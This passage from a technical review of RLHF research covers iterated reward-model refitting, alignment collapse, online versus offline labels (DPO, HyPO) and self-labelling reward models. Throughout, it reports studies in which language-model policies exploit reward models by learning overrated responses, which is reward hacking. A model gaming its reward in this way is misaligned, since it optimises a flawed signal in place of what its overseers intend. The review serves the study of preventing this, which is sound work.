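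The results for the starting point show that exploitation is hard to undo. A policy that continued from the previous round kept its exploitative behaviour, and its responses had become less varied, which left less to learn from. Even starting from the point in between did not fix the runs with the worst overoptimisation. Restarting avoids these problems, but the policy has to relearn any useful behaviour from the new reward model.

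Average scores can hide errors in the reward model, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the learned and gold rewards, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In each round, the difference between the distributions first shrank, then grew as the policy moved far from its starting point. The reward model was therefore least reliable for the most heavily optimised responses, even in later rounds.

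More rounds may not remove these errors. A reward model is *stable* if training a policy on it and then refitting it to that policy's responses leaves it unchanged. Earlier theory gives conditions under which repeated refitting reaches a stable model, but the loop generally doesn't meet them, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the policy. A stable model would also be accurate only on its own policy's responses, so it might still wrongly score a different policy's responses.

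The models were small, and the same gold model provided the labels and scored the result. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the loop works when human labellers make mistakes.

### When refitting reinforces errors

Refitting can also make errors worse, according to Gauthier and colleagues. Ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed, but the policy's responses become training data for the next reward model. If the policy concentrates on responses that the current model overrates, refitting on them may strengthen the mistake. The researchers call this *alignment collapse*.

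They calculated how a policy that took its effect on the next refit into account would value each response. In the simplest version, its reward is

r − γ(r − U)g,

where r is the predicted reward, U is the true value of the response, g measures how strongly training on the response would change its score, and γ sets the size of the correction. An overrated response becomes less attractive, especially if the next refit would change its score a lot. The true value is unknown in practice, so the method estimates the correction from the last refit. If that refit lowered a response's score from 3 to 2.6, the method assumes that the score is still too high and lowers it further.

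To test this, the researchers trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 iterations. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers to 817 questions with those of a model trained in the usual way. Excluding ties, the corrected version won 63 per cent of comparisons when it could use the labeller's true preferences, and 55 per cent when it used the estimate. These results don't show whether the usual training made the model worse or just improved it less.

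Only the reward model's final layer could be trained in this test. In smaller experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, so a more flexible one might have reduced the problem without any correction. The policy also kept training without a restart, and in one of the smaller experiments the reward model learned from only the latest 50 samples. Wolf's group instead got its best results by restarting the policy and keeping all the labels.

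### Fixed labels, new responses and new labels

In this literature, "online" can mean that people keep labelling new responses, or only that the policy keeps generating new responses for a fixed reward model to score.

If no more labels will arrive, Xiong and colleagues recommend being pessimistic by subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from the predicted reward. One way is to train five reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance between their scores. UBP2 instead gives a robot extra reward for uncertainty. Both approaches can be right, because seeking out uncertain behaviour is useful only while somebody can still label it.

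When new labels are available, they use two policies. One writes the best responses it can, while the other looks for responses whose relative quality is uncertain, without moving too far from the first. If the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best policy is at most roughly proportional to

d² / ε².

Halving the remaining gap can therefore take four times as many labels. The guarantee doesn't require the first labels to cover good responses.

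A large network's uncertainty is hard to estimate, so developers use simpler ways to get different responses. Anthropic compared versions from different stages of training, and Meta also varied how randomly the model chose its words. Developers can also have the model write n responses and take the one with the highest predicted reward. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the original is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 1.2 nats for eight responses.

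In an experiment with a gold reward model, Xiong and colleagues gave one group of methods 77,000 comparisons in advance. Another group started with 25,000 and received 52,000 more during training. They report that the new labels improved performance and that their methods significantly outperformed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Together with Anthropic's test, this is good evidence that labels on the current policy's responses help more than the same number collected in advance.

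#### Why new responses help even without new labels

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses "online" in the second sense. It compares DPO, which can learn from stored responses alone, with training against a fixed reward model that scores new responses. Both methods use the same fixed set of labels.

DPO can give probability to responses that nobody has labelled. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C. A and B are equally good, so the best policy keeps the same probabilities. If DPO slightly underestimates both, it might give each a probability of 0.45, leaving 0.10 for C, although no label supports C. The DPO loss is computed only on the stored answers, so this error barely changes it. But when the policy writes new responses, some will be C, and the KL penalty will be enormous because the reference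 policy never gives that answer.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO is guaranteed to find a good policy only if its labelled data cover every possible response. Reinforcement learning needs good coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, as long as the reward model's outputs are bounded. Even this condition can be hard to meet, because a policy with a small KL divergence can still make some rare responses far more likely.

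They then extended DPO with a KL penalty on new, unlabelled responses and called the result HyPO. On a text summarisation task, with GPT-4 judging the summaries, three runs per setting gave these averages.

| Model size | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL | HyPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42% | 46% | 45 | 27 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44% | 51% | 69 | 49 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy and produced better summaries, but its win rate was still below that of PPO with a reward model. New responses therefore help even without new labels, though unlabelled responses can't correct the reward model's errors.

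*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model without collecting new data by giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to write. The corrected model let the policy keep improving after standard training had stalled. However, reweighting can't supply a label for a kind of response that never appeared in the old data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead makes small updates to the reward model throughout policy training, using information from the policy.

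### Reward models that label their own data

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, let a reward model produce most of its own labels. It starts with 15 per cent of the human labels and then repeats these steps:

1. The model gives each response in a set of unlabelled pairs a score between 0 and 1.
2. The program keeps pairs in which one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, and labels the higher-scoring one as better.
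3. The model trains on these labels together with the earlier ones.

If too few pairs pass this test, the program keeps pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3, even if both responses seem good or both seem bad. If too few pairs pass that test too, the process stops. The next table shows the percentage of labels in the test data that a model with 8 billion parameters agreed with.

| Dataset | 15% of the labels | With its own labels added | All the original labels |
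|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversations | 56.9 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Summaries | 58.0 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| General instructions (labels from GPT-4) | 62.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Programming questions | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the models tested. The second round helped least, and lowered one model's accuracy, because it mostly added more easy pairs. Switching to harder pairs in the third round brought further gains. On the programming questions, 15 per cent of the labels worked as well as all of them, so there was little left to gain.

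Huang and colleagues also argue mathematically that accuracy can't fall if the starting model and its confident labels are right more than half the time, but a model that is right 70 per cent of the time could get worse by training on labels that are right only 55 per cent of the time. Their second round included a decline.

The researchers trained the policy only once, after the reward model was finished, so the results don't show whether a reward model can stay accurate by labelling the policy's responses itself as the policy changes. If the policy has found a response that the reward model wrongly scores highly, the reward model will probably label it as better and reinforce the mistake. SURF may have had this problem on Cheetah. Self-labelling can add to a small set of human labels, but new human labels are still needed when the policy starts to exploit the reward.

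### What carries over from robots and games

The most consistent finding is that labelling should continue during training, using the policy's latest behaviour. This holds for simulated robots, Atari games and language models, with both human and scripted labels. Policies can also exploit a frozen reward model in all three settings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished language model with new human judgements and with prompts designed to make it fail.

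Wolf's best procedure also resembles the proposal to train a series of fresh agents and label each one's behaviour. Its results suggest that this makes a reward model more reusable and that most of the benefit comes in the first three rounds. But unlike a fresh walker, each new copy of a language model starts out competent and close to the labelled responses.

The evidence on ensembles is less consistent. In McKinney's grid, averaging five networks removed the harmful false rewards, while Wolf's combined models clearly helped only when they were larger. These results don't contradict each other, because the ensembles were built differently. McKinney's group fitted all five networks alongside the same agent, whereas Wolf's group combined models from different rounds, and the earlier ones hadn't been trained on the later policies' responses.

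Wolf's group kept the number of labels and the amount of policy training the same in every round, so its results don't show whether asking for more labels early would help or how the amount of training matters. On HalfCheetah, more training between labelling rounds produced better co-trained agents but reward models that were worse for training new agents from scratch. Developers who restart the policy each round could check for the same effect by varying the number of training steps with a fixed label budget.

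PPO is on-policy, so relabelling matters only to developers who reuse old responses with stored scores.
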